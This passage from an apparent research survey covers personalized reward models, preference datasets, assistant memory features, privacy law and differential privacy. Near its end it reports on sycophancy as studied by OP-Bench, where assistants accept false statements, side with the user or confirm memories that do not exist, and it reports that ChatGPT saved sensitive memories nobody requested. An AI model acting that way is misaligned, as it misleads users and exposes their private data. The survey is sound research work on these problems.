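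Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulated their users instead. They collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts from strong models and had ten existing reward models score every answer. Each simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores:

user's score for an answer = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₀ × score₁₀

Zollo and colleagues' simulated users disagree with one another more than users simulated with persona prompts do. Among 1,000 of them, one answer wins a majority on only about half of the prompts, compared with about 90% for personas. But unlike people, they never contradict themselves. Their preferences are also weighted sums of a few basic rewards, exactly as LoRe and PReF assume, so testing on these users favors such methods. Zollo and colleagues offer them as a testbed for developing methods and do not claim that they closely resemble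 people.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | 1,500 people | 3,603 people | Any number of simulated users |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | As many as needed |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 | As many as needed |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | All users |
| Source of the answers | 21 models, sampled independently | Mostly one model, told to vary its answers | Eight models |

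### Answers too alike to choose between

Someone who has lost a relative and wants religious comfort cannot show that preference by choosing among four secular answers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this happens often. In their survey, nationally representative samples from the five countries each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Each prompt had two answers expressing opposite values, a balanced answer, and the default answer of Llama 3.3. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular values, and "survival" values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

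People's choices were spread across all four combinations of traditional or secular and survival-oriented or self-expressive values. The 21 language models, answering freely in English, almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

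The remedy is to request all four answers at once and ask for diverse values, so that the model avoids repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, and it raised the two shares to 60% and 53% with a single model. To test whether this matters for training, they had GPT-4o choose between answers to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, then trained models on its choices. When the answers had been written independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, which is no better than chance. They won about 70% to 90% of the time when trained with the varied answers.

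GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, and each model learned one value instead of a real person's mixture. The experiment therefore shows that a dataset must contain a contrast before any method can learn a preference about it, but it does not show whether varied answers make individuals predictable.

The survey may also overstate how much people differ, because each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, assuming the prompts were split equally between the two. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the participant's position was the average. If someone chose at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.41 per choice and 0.41/√7 ≈ 0.15 for the average. About a third of people with no leaning would therefore score more than 0.15 from the middle, so part of the spread would appear even if everyone had the same values.

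### Eight methods on five to eight users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Two have simulated users, and the third contains real people's judgments of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | Users | Items on which at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 6 simulated | 98% | 51–59% |
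| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 16% | 33–93% |

The choice of method mattered most where users strongly disagreed, with gaps of up to 36% between methods. On the Reddit summaries, all the methods except retrieval performed about equally well. The simple approach of training a separate reward model for each user came second on every dataset. A reward-model version of P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user and shares everything else across users, performed best, improving on separate models by up to 6%. Retrieval scored close to chance, probably because the 7-billion-parameter model could not infer much from three examples.

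Separate models did well partly because they had plenty of data. The datasets contain 53,000 to 333,000 samples for a handful of users, whereas the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, Group Preference Optimization worked best and came close to separate models trained on the full data. Separate models also learned the preferences of the one PersonalLLM user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model with user vectors learned them only partly, despite scoring higher on average.

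Personalizing a reward model can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for both and trained it further on individual users' choices. They then tested whether it still preferred the safer or more correct answer. Its accuracy fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated datasets but barely changed after training on the Reddit summaries. An assistant trained on the model's scores might behave worse, but the study did not train one.

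They also define the "room for personalization", the most that any method could gain:

room = accuracy allowed by the user's own consistency − accuracy of the pooled model

In the earlier 60/40 example, where the majority likes short answers, suppose each user picks the length they like with probability q. A perfect personal model is right with probability q, while a pooled model that always predicts "short" is right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). The difference is 0.4(2q − 1), or 24 percentage points if q is 0.8 and 12 if q is 0.65. If only 10% of users are in the minority and q is 0.65, the difference is 3 points. Simulated users are perfectly consistent (q = 1), so personalization can improve accuracy more for them than for real people with the same tastes.

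### Splitting shared taste from personal taste

A personalized model can beat an ordinary one without learning anything personal. Training on a dataset also teaches it what people in that dataset generally like. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated the two effects by splitting each user's weights:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

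As in LoRe, e(x, y)ᵀV gives the answer's basic rewards. All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together and penalizes large weights to keep the model from memorizing the training data.

Setting every user's personal term δ_u to zero after training removes the personalization and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 preference pairs each, the personal terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues removed their penalty on δ_u to check whether it had suppressed real differences between users, but this did not change the result. The personal terms also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least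 250.

A second test scored each person's held-out choices with someone else's weights. If the weights captured personal taste, the swap should make the results worse. It made almost no difference on Community Alignment or on PRISM, where the test covered 1,029 people.

In a third test, the researchers fixed V and w̄ and fitted only δ_u for 60 people who had been absent from training.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
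|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The original reward model scored 63.8% on the same people, so learning the population's general preferences added almost 3 points, even for new users. Adapting to the individual never improved on that result.

A method may find no differences between users because it can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences and tried to recover them. They first invented 60 users with conflicting tastes. In one run, a user's own weights predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights shared by everybody. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. They then altered PRISM's embeddings to give two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to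 83% with it, so 15 pairs can be enough to detect a strong, simple difference between users.

### The formatting error behind LoRe's accuracy

The same study found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could score almost perfectly by detecting the brackets, even on held-out pairs, which had the same flaw. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it had started from. According to the study, private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicated that the bug had affected their published accuracies.

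The code also mistakenly used a column of numbers from an internal layer of the reward model as its reference point, instead of the weights that produce the score. With both errors fixed, LoRe scored about 3 points below the original reward model on Community Alignment, while the new method scored 3 points above it. LoRe had memorized its training data, reaching 99.5% accuracy on that data but 61% on held-out pairs. Its low-rank design may still work with better safeguards against memorization, but the published accuracies are no longer evidence that the design works.

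### What the missing effect can show

On these two datasets, a LoRe-style model that stored weights for each user would have predicted choices no better than one without them. The test has several limits, and it does not show that people have the same tastes.

The ± 0.0019 measures variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people. Community Alignment asks people to pick one answer out of four, which yields three pairs, so each person's 225 pairs probably represent only about 75 decisions. PRISM has far fewer per person.

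All the embeddings came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was originally trained to predict general preferences and may have discarded details on which people differ. Testing with planted preferences cannot detect such a loss, because the researchers defined those preferences within the embeddings. The preferences planted in PRISM were also strong. Even the weakest was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' embeddings, and the study did not establish how weak a preference could be before the method missed it.

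### Gains reported with real people

Other teams do report gains on real choices. PLUS, which summarizes each user, predicted PRISM participants' choices 3.1 points better than an ordinary reward model, though only for people whose earlier conversations were in its training data. *P-GenRM* (2026) writes several scoring schemes for each user and also uses schemes from similar users. On choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, it beat the previous best method by an average of 2.77% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

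*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRe's weighted sum but trains it differently. The method starts every user from the same weights, takes a few training steps on some of the user's choices, and tests the adapted weights on the user's other choices. It then adjusts the starting weights and the basic rewards to improve later adaptation, with extra emphasis on users it predicts badly. The paper reports consistent improvements over rival methods. The paper predates the account of LoRe's bug, so any LoRe results it relies on may need rechecking.

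Beating a rival method does not show whether the gain comes from personalization or from preferences that users share. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on its starting model by 3 points, all of it from shared preferences. PReF's test on volunteers does not separate the two sources. ComPO's test with swapped community names does so for communities, but not for individuals.

One clear individual difference in PRISM concerns how people use the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 participants:

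person's rating = a × reward model's score + b

The offset b is high for a generous rater, and the slope a is high for someone who uses the whole scale. Raj pulled each person's estimates toward the average, as partial pooling does, and the typical error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Much of this gain came from the offset, since some improvement remained when the reward scores were scrambled. Demographics could not replace the individual estimates. Of six recorded characteristics, only gender had a detectable relationship with either the offset or the slope, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the offset.

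Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.34% because changing a positive slope or an offset never reverses the order of two answers. For example, someone who rates two answers 90 and 80 and someone who rates them 50 and 40 both prefer the first. Raj's result is therefore not evidence about whether people rank answers differently, but it does show that a study can find real, stable differences between PRISM's participants that would never help an assistant choose between two answers.

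### Benchmarks where the user's wishes are known

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided noisy choices by constructing the preferences. It used 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different person and paired with a list of that person's needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs and the second kind about 1.5.

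None of 17 general reward models and language models picked the right answer more than 76% of the time in any subject area. The models did not receive the person's history in the main test, so these scores don't measure how well they use one. They beat chance because some personal needs are widely shared and because the checkers rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy. When a separately trained model first turned the history into a list of likely needs, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the models received the true list, which suggests that the hard step, as with AlignX, was inferring what the person wanted.

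Five reward models fine-tuned on other people's preference data, four of them with personalization methods, scored between 49% and 68%. The benchmark has only one question per person, which puts several of these models at a disadvantage because they were designed to learn from repeated choices by the same user.

Ma and colleagues also point out that an earlier benchmark, confusingly called PersonalRewardBench, keeps only the PRISM and Chatbot Arena questions that suit personalization. *P-GenRM* used that benchmark, whereas Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM without the filter. If personal taste matters for only a few questions, the filter would enlarge an effect that disappears in the full dataset.

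### Picking the best draft for a user

Personal reward models can also choose among drafts in writing tasks, where a user's real text shows what the user would have written. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had a model write up to 30 drafts for each request and compared ways of choosing one. Draft quality was the overlap with the user's own text. Their approximation for the chosen draft's quality is

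quality ≈ average draft + ρ × spread of the drafts × c × √(ln N)

where N is the number of drafts, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. Going from 5 drafts to 30 raises √(ln N) from 1.27 to 1.84, so six times as much writing yields a gain only 45% larger. If ρ is zero, extra drafts are wasted.

On product reviews, separate reward models for each user did worse than one global model. Their average correlation was slightly higher (0.43 against 0.40), but it fell below 0.1 for a quarter of users, and for none under the global model. In a closer analysis of news headlines, such failures occurred mostly among users whose drafts were all similar in quality. Their reward models had learned to give every draft nearly the same score.

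The proposed fix has the reward model predict a variance σ² along with each score μ. If y is the draft's true quality, the loss is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The gradient of the improved loss with respect to the predicted score μ is (μ − y)/σ². An error of 0.2 gives a gradient of 20 when σ² is 0.01 but only 5 when σ² is 0.04, so examples that the model cannot predict distort what it learns from the others less. Across five writing tasks, the share of failing users fell from 15% to zero, and the new models achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Zhang and He tested only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each task. Their main comparison also has no global model with the improved loss, so it does not separate the benefit of that loss from the benefit of personal data.

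*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used a much smaller ranker, a network with 2.8 million weights. It scores each draft using the internal representations that the writing model has already computed for the request, the user's profile and the draft. When choosing among 64 drafts, it outperformed four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion weights on all nine datasets tested. The best of those reward models captured at most 23% of the improvement available from perfect selection.

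The ranker also roughly matched VPL and beat PReF and LoRe on recommendation texts, without using any preference pairs from the target user. The researchers then gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples. For every trained method, including their own, the overlap score changed by at most 0.0008, while typical scores were 0.15 to 0.27. They attribute this to the writing model having the user's profile in its prompt, which made the drafts personal already. The methods then only had to judge which draft looked most like text a user would write, and one judge could do that for everyone.

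### Four explanations for the conflict

Noisy choices must account for some of the missing effect. In the Reward Basis Decomposition study, shared weights predicted 63% of PRISM choices, and nobody knows how close that is to the highest accuracy the noise allows. Measuring that limit requires asking people the same question twice, and preference datasets rarely include repeated questions. But noise would have to be extreme to explain the whole missing effect. In the 60/40 example, even if users followed their own taste only 65% of the time, personalization could still raise accuracy by 12 points, which these tests would probably have detected. Noise could hide personal taste more easily if most people also agreed on most questions.

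A shortage of pairs explains the PRISM result better than the Community Alignment result. If a user picks long answers 65% of the time, fifteen choices between a longer and a shorter answer will show the correct preference 89% of the time. If only three of the fifteen pairs differ in length, the figure drops to 72%, and a model has to learn many other traits from the same few pairs. But the Community Alignment users who made the most choices gained nothing either, though there were few of them and even they made far fewer choices than the users in Dong and colleagues' datasets.

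A narrow range of candidate answers could also explain the result on PRISM, where the answers were sampled independently. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where the answers were deliberately varied to avoid that problem. They might still vary in the wrong ways, since answers that differ in religious or political values do not help to identify a user who cares mainly about tone.

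The remaining possibility is that individuals differ less, or less consistently, than personalization research has assumed. The five Reddit annotators agreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, so personalization could add little. People may also have strong preferences that change with the request. Sui and colleagues found that the shared adapter directions that helped varied more between one person's requests than between people. A model that gives each user one fixed set of weights would treat someone who wants brief answers about code and long ones about health as an average user.

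Community Alignment contains the data for a sharper test, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If dissent is mostly noise, someone's disagreement with the majority on one prompt should not help predict their answer on a similar one. If it does help, the personal differences are real and current reward models are missing them.

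## Memory in deployed assistants and the privacy of profiles, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have not settled whether a stored profile helps an assistant predict what a real person will prefer, but companies already keep such profiles for hundreds of millions of people. Their products mostly remember names, plans and constraints rather than which answers people chose. This makes the products useful in ways that preference tests don't measure, but it also means they store much more private material than a list of preference weights.

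### From custom instructions to imported memories

The simplest features rely on users to state their preferences. Custom instructions are a text box where people describe themselves and how they want ChatGPT to answer, and a menu of preset personalities changes its tone. With memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, ChatGPT also writes its own notes about the user. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

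On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as saved notes. Paying users in the UK and the European Economic Area had to wait, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the next major upgrade on 4 June 2026. It relies on a summary that a background process keeps rewriting. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI also made it practical to offer the feature to free users by cutting the computing power needed to serve them about fivefold.

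Google's Gemini assistant started using past chats by default in some countries on 13 August 2025, as 9to5Google (2025) reported. In January 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini consult a user's Gmail, photos and search history. The feature is off until the user chooses which apps to connect, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

Anthropic added memory to its assistant, Claude, for business customers on 11 September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and extended it to free users in March 2026. Since a redesign in August 2026, Claude has saved short files on separate topics, and users can read, edit and delete these files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting. It never stores some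 details, such as immigration status and criminal history.

Meta's assistant remembers details from private chats with it on WhatsApp and Messenger (Meta, *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, 2025). It can combine these details with a user's home location and the videos they have watched, according to MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'*. Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with the assistant to choose ads. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant.

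Users can also move their memories between companies. Sanglaji (2026) announced Google's import tool in *Make the switch* on 26 March 2026. Users paste a prompt from Gemini into a rival assistant, then paste the reply back into Gemini. They can also upload an archive of whole conversations. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, according to its page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Anthropic had released a similar tool earlier in March. Willison (2026) published Anthropic's prompt, a request for every detail the rival has stored, word for word where possible.

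Text profiles, unlike learned vectors, can move between companies this way, but any mistakes in them move too. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that such a record contains more of a system's inferences about what people meant than of what they actually said. If a summary moves without the chats it was based on, the new company cannot check it against them.

### Retrieval in practice, and what companies leave out

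Of the five designs, these features most resemble retrieved user profiles. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude searches past chats through retrieval-augmented generation. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a "context packing problem", the problem of getting the useful parts of a large personal archive into the model's input. ChatGPT's summary resembles the written summaries in PLUS, although OpenAI doesn't say it trains the summary to predict users' choices. Custom instructions and preset personalities work like the plain-language descriptions and labels used in persona prompting. None of these announcements mentions a reward model or an adapter for an individual user.

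Users can see only part of what personalizes an answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details and the list of sources below an answer may not show every factor behind it. The companies' help pages don't explain in detail how their systems decide what to keep or how often their inferences are wrong. OpenAI reports that its 2026 system did better in tests of recalling facts, following stated preferences and staying up to date. But a model can use a stored fact correctly and still give an answer that the person likes less.

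### Inside 2,050 ChatGPT memories

Outside researchers have seen real memories only because users donated them. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and pass them on, which produced a dataset of 825,000 exchanges. By mid-2025, most participants had revealed personal data in their chats, and the kinds of data had become more varied.

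Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 80 of these histories and found 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. They searched the message behind each memory for requests such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found one in only 84 cases, so ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detected request. The true share of unrequested memories may be lower, because the search terms listed in the study are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

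GPT-4o judged that 28% of the memories contained personal data as EU law defines it. It also judged that 7% of all memories (about 144) contained data in the law's "special categories", such as health and religion, with health the most common. OpenAI says it steers ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details unless the user asks. But even if all 84 memories that users asked ChatGPT to save were sensitive, about 60 other sensitive memories were saved without a request. These counts are rough because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time.

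The 28% figure also relies on a narrower definition of personal data than the law's, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. "User likes Nirvana" contains no name, but it is stored in someone's account. On the legal reading, nearly all 2,050 memories are personal data, and the 28% includes only those in which GPT-4o recognized personal details when it saw the memory by itself.

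The researchers found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Some of these memories were intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological memories recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. An assistant can hardly adapt to people without storing some preferences or goals.

The study describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users had said. The underlying measure is the average share of a memory's words that appear in the user's messages and earlier memories. It fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Shared words don't prove that a memory is true, so they also had GPT-4o judge whether each one followed from the conversation:

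| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows amount to about 185 memories. Some were supported by uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana", which came from a request for bands similar to Nirvana.

The donations ended in January 2026, before OpenAI's June upgrade and Anthropic's August redesign. The study also covers only the saved notes, although ChatGPT had also been drawing on past chats since April 2025. Its percentages therefore describe one part of an older system, and they come from people who each had at least 100 conversations.

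### Traits that nobody stated

Several harmless remarks can together suggest a sensitive trait. Suppose that 5% of users have a certain illness, so the odds are 1 to 19. A user mentions being tired, changing their diet and sleeping badly, and each remark is three times as common among people with the illness as among people without it. If the remarks are independent within each group, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 19, a probability of 59%, although the user never mentioned being ill.

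Dash and colleagues tested how much more a system could extract by saving memories more often. They trained open models to write memories as ChatGPT does, then applied them to prompts from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because they had first removed prompts in which GPT-4o detected nothing personal. But 12,784 of the 20,921 prompts without a memory (61%) remained, so a history can hold a lot of personal information even if the list of memories is short.

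Inferences can also be wrong, as many of AlignX's were. Android Authority reports an example from Google in which Gemini infers that a parent loves golf, when the parent is only supporting a child who plays. That mistake is minor, but a wrong inference about illness or religion could distort advice for months before the user notices.

### Memories in the wrong place

Even a correct memory can cause harm outside the setting where the user shared it. Someone who tells an assistant about a divorce to get legal advice may not want it to appear in a work document. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving each project its own memory. Meta shares remembered details across a user's linked accounts. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use memories to write web searches, for example by adding a dietary restriction to a restaurant query, so part of a profile can leave the chat.

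Systems can also store fiction as fact. Dash and colleagues found a case in which a user asked ChatGPT to make someone's job "more interesting", and a memory then recorded a new occupation, creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. The PersistBench benchmark, covered in the next section, tests how often models bring up memories where they don't belong.

A security failure can expose more when an assistant combines data from several services. Anyone who breaks into a Google account, for example, could get the information Gemini has gathered from them (Fortune, 2026). Advertising raises a separate concern, because people may have confided in an assistant without expecting it to affect the ads they see. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, objected to Meta's plan to use chats for advertising partly because chat data is more sensitive than ordinary records of behavior.

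### What each design reveals

The five designs store very different things, and the easiest to read are not always the easiest to delete.

| Design | Stored for each user | Can the user read and correct it? | What may remain after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group model | A group name | Yes | The user's influence on the group's model |
| Conditioning token | A label, a description or a learned vector | Words, yes; a vector, no | The user's influence on the shared model |
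| Retrieved profile | Chats, ratings or a summary | Yes, if the company shows all of it | Copies in logs and summaries |
| Steerable reward model | Weights, a vector or a summary | A summary, yes; numbers, hardly | The user's influence on the shared model |
| Low-rank adapter | Millions of numbers | No | The history kept for retraining |

Even a one-word profile can be sensitive if it names the user's religion. Profiles stored as text reveal the most, and the company can read them unless only the user holds the encryption key. Anthropic encrypts stored memories, which protects them if someone steals a disk but doesn't necessarily keep them from the company. Employers may have access too. The owner of a business account can't view an employee's memories in Claude's settings, but Anthropic includes memories in the data exports that administrators can make.

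Removing a fact from an assistant's memory often takes several steps. ChatGPT users may need to delete it from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option doesn't delete the source, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary. The redesign made memories easier to edit, but users who delete a conversation must now delete the related memories themselves.

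Anyone who has a user's vector or adapter and the matching model can test what it does, even though the numbers look anonymous. They could ask the model a hundred contested questions, with and without the vector, and see which way its answers shift. The recall tests in *User as Engram* showed that adapters can even reveal exact facts.

A small file can also identify someone. Telling a million users apart takes only 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. LINEUP's eight-number code takes up 128 bits, but it would identify a person only if two separate samples of their chats produced similar codes and different people's codes differed.

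A model that personalizes poorly can still compromise privacy. If it memorizes its training data, as LoRe did, it can expose a person's past choices while being little help with future ones. But the low-dimensional designs reveal less about demographics than text can. For example, the two numbers that PEBS fitted to each person's ratings were almost unrelated to that person's recorded characteristics.

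### Keeping the profile on the device

The most direct protection is to store a profile only on the user's phone or computer. If the assistant runs there too, the company doesn't need to see the profile or the request. But a phone can run only a small model, and a user who loses the phone may lose the profile too. If the main model runs on a server, the device has to send the relevant records with each request. Storing the profile locally still avoids a permanent central archive, but each request exposes those records to the server.

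A steerable reward model allows a compromise in which the server sends several drafts and the phone ranks them with private weights that never leave the phone. However, the server has to write and send every draft, and the user's reply may reveal to the server which draft ranked first.

Another option is to remove personal details before sending a request. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 prompts, their annotators judged the rewritten prompts as useful as the originals in 87% to 91% of cases. Medical questions that depend on a person's age or symptoms would be harder to rewrite, and an assistant that receives only general questions can't learn to personalize its answers.

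Developers also need data from many people to train the shared parts of a model. Federated training lets them learn from users' devices without collecting the raw data:

1. The server sends the current model to a set of devices.
2. Each device trains the model briefly on its own user's preference pairs.
3. The device returns the change in the weights but not the pairs.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

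If user u has n_u of the N preference pairs, a common update rule is

new weights = old weights + Σ (n_u/N) × change_u, summed over the users

This suits designs like LoRe, because devices can train the shared table together and keep each person's weights private. But the formula gives someone with 1,000 pairs a hundred times the influence of someone with ten. Developers can count everyone equally instead, though the changes from people with little data are noisier.

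Federated training uses battery power and network bandwidth, and it excludes people whose devices are too old or seldom online. It does not anonymize the data, because a change in the weights can reveal something about the pairs that produced it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, hides the individual changes and shows the server only their sum. Hiding them also makes it harder for developers to find faulty data or notice that the model is failing a particular group.

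### Why noise hurts small groups

Even a sum can give someone away, for instance if an attacker knows everyone else's contribution. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The parameter ε sets how strong the protection is. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, so the result reveals very little about that person, such as whether they prefer short answers.

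Suppose a developer wants to know what share of each group prefers short answers, and the group sizes are public. One person can change a group's count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise to the count with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 people when ε = 0.1. The required noise is the same for groups of any size because it must hide one person in each case.

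| People in the group | Typical error, ε = 0.1 | Typical error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 percentage points | 0.014 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 0.28 points |
| 20 | 71 points | 7.1 points |

At the stricter setting, the figure for the large group is almost exact, but the figure for the group of 20 is useless. Weaker protection reduces the error, while merging small groups hides the differences the developer wanted to measure. The problem is worst for intersectional groups because they are small.

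Private training also reduces the influence of some people more than others. The usual method caps each person's effect on the model and then adds noise, and the cap most affects people whose choices the model predicts badly. Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer short answers and the Bradley–Terry model has learned this split. Each person in the majority contributes a gradient of 0.1 to the reward gap, and each person in the minority contributes 0.9 in the opposite direction, so the two sides balance at 9 each. A cap of 0.5 cuts the minority's total to 5. If p is the predicted probability of choosing the short answer, the model now settles where 90 × (1 − p) = 5, which gives p = 94.4%. The minority's apparent share therefore falls from 10% to 5.6% even before the developer adds noise.

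These protections apply to the shared model. A private profile that stays on its owner's device needs no noise, so combining the two can protect people's contributions without making their own profiles less accurate. The shared model may still represent minorities badly, which limits what those users' private weights can express.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling to include any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's preferences, interests, health or behavior. A company that profiles its users must have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the users' own interests don't outweigh. It must also tell users what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and keep the data accurate.

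Stricter rules apply to special categories of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Processing such data is illegal unless an exception applies, and the most obvious exception for a general assistant is explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these rules can cover data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. An inferred illness can therefore need the same protection as a stated one, so leaving out messages that openly mention health may not be enough to keep a profile outside these rules.

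People can have mistakes in their data corrected and can ask for a copy of it, which is how Karnam and colleagues obtained the histories. The company must normally respond within a month and in an intelligible form, which a bare list of weights would hardly be. People can also object to profiling, and the company must stop if the profiling is for direct marketing. An advertising system without an opt-out, like the one Fortune described, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Another provision restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It would rarely apply to the tone of an answer but could apply to an assistant that screens job applicants.

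The right to deletion applies only under certain conditions, such as when people withdraw the consent on which the processing depends, when the company no longer needs the data, or when it processed the data illegally. Exceptions include data that the company needs for legal claims. When the right applies, the company has to delete the memory rather than just hide it, and is responsible for finding the copies itself.

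The GDPR has no separate rule for model weights. A company can delete a private adapter and the history behind it, but a shared reward model or a group's model may still contain traces of a person's choices. If someone could use those weights to recover information about an identifiable person, the weights may count as personal data. Removing one person's influence could then require retraining the model without that person's data.

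## Over-personalization, sycophancy and echo chambers, 2025 to 2026

Even an accurate, lawful and secure user profile can make an assistant's answers worse. If the profile records a user's mistaken belief, the assistant may repeat it instead of correcting it. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or balance. Researchers also worry that personalized assistants could become echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views they already hold and come to hold them more strongly.

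These worries involve three separate claims: that single answers bend toward the user, that users' own views harden over time, and that whole populations drift apart. Researchers can test whether answers bend just by asking a model the same question with and without a user profile. To test whether views harden, they have to follow people for weeks or months and compare them with similar people who used an ordinary assistant. Testing for drift requires measuring the distance between groups. There is plenty of evidence that answers bend, but hardly any that views harden or populations drift apart.

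### Memories in answers that don't need them

Over-personalization means using information about a user where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built a test for it with 1,700 questions, based on long conversations by 20 users. They looked for three faults:

- Irrelevance: the assistant brings up the user's life for no reason, for instance by mentioning cooking when a food lover asks how two web protocols differ.
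- Sycophancy: it accepts a false statement, always takes the user's side in a moral dilemma, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist.
- Repetition: it gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

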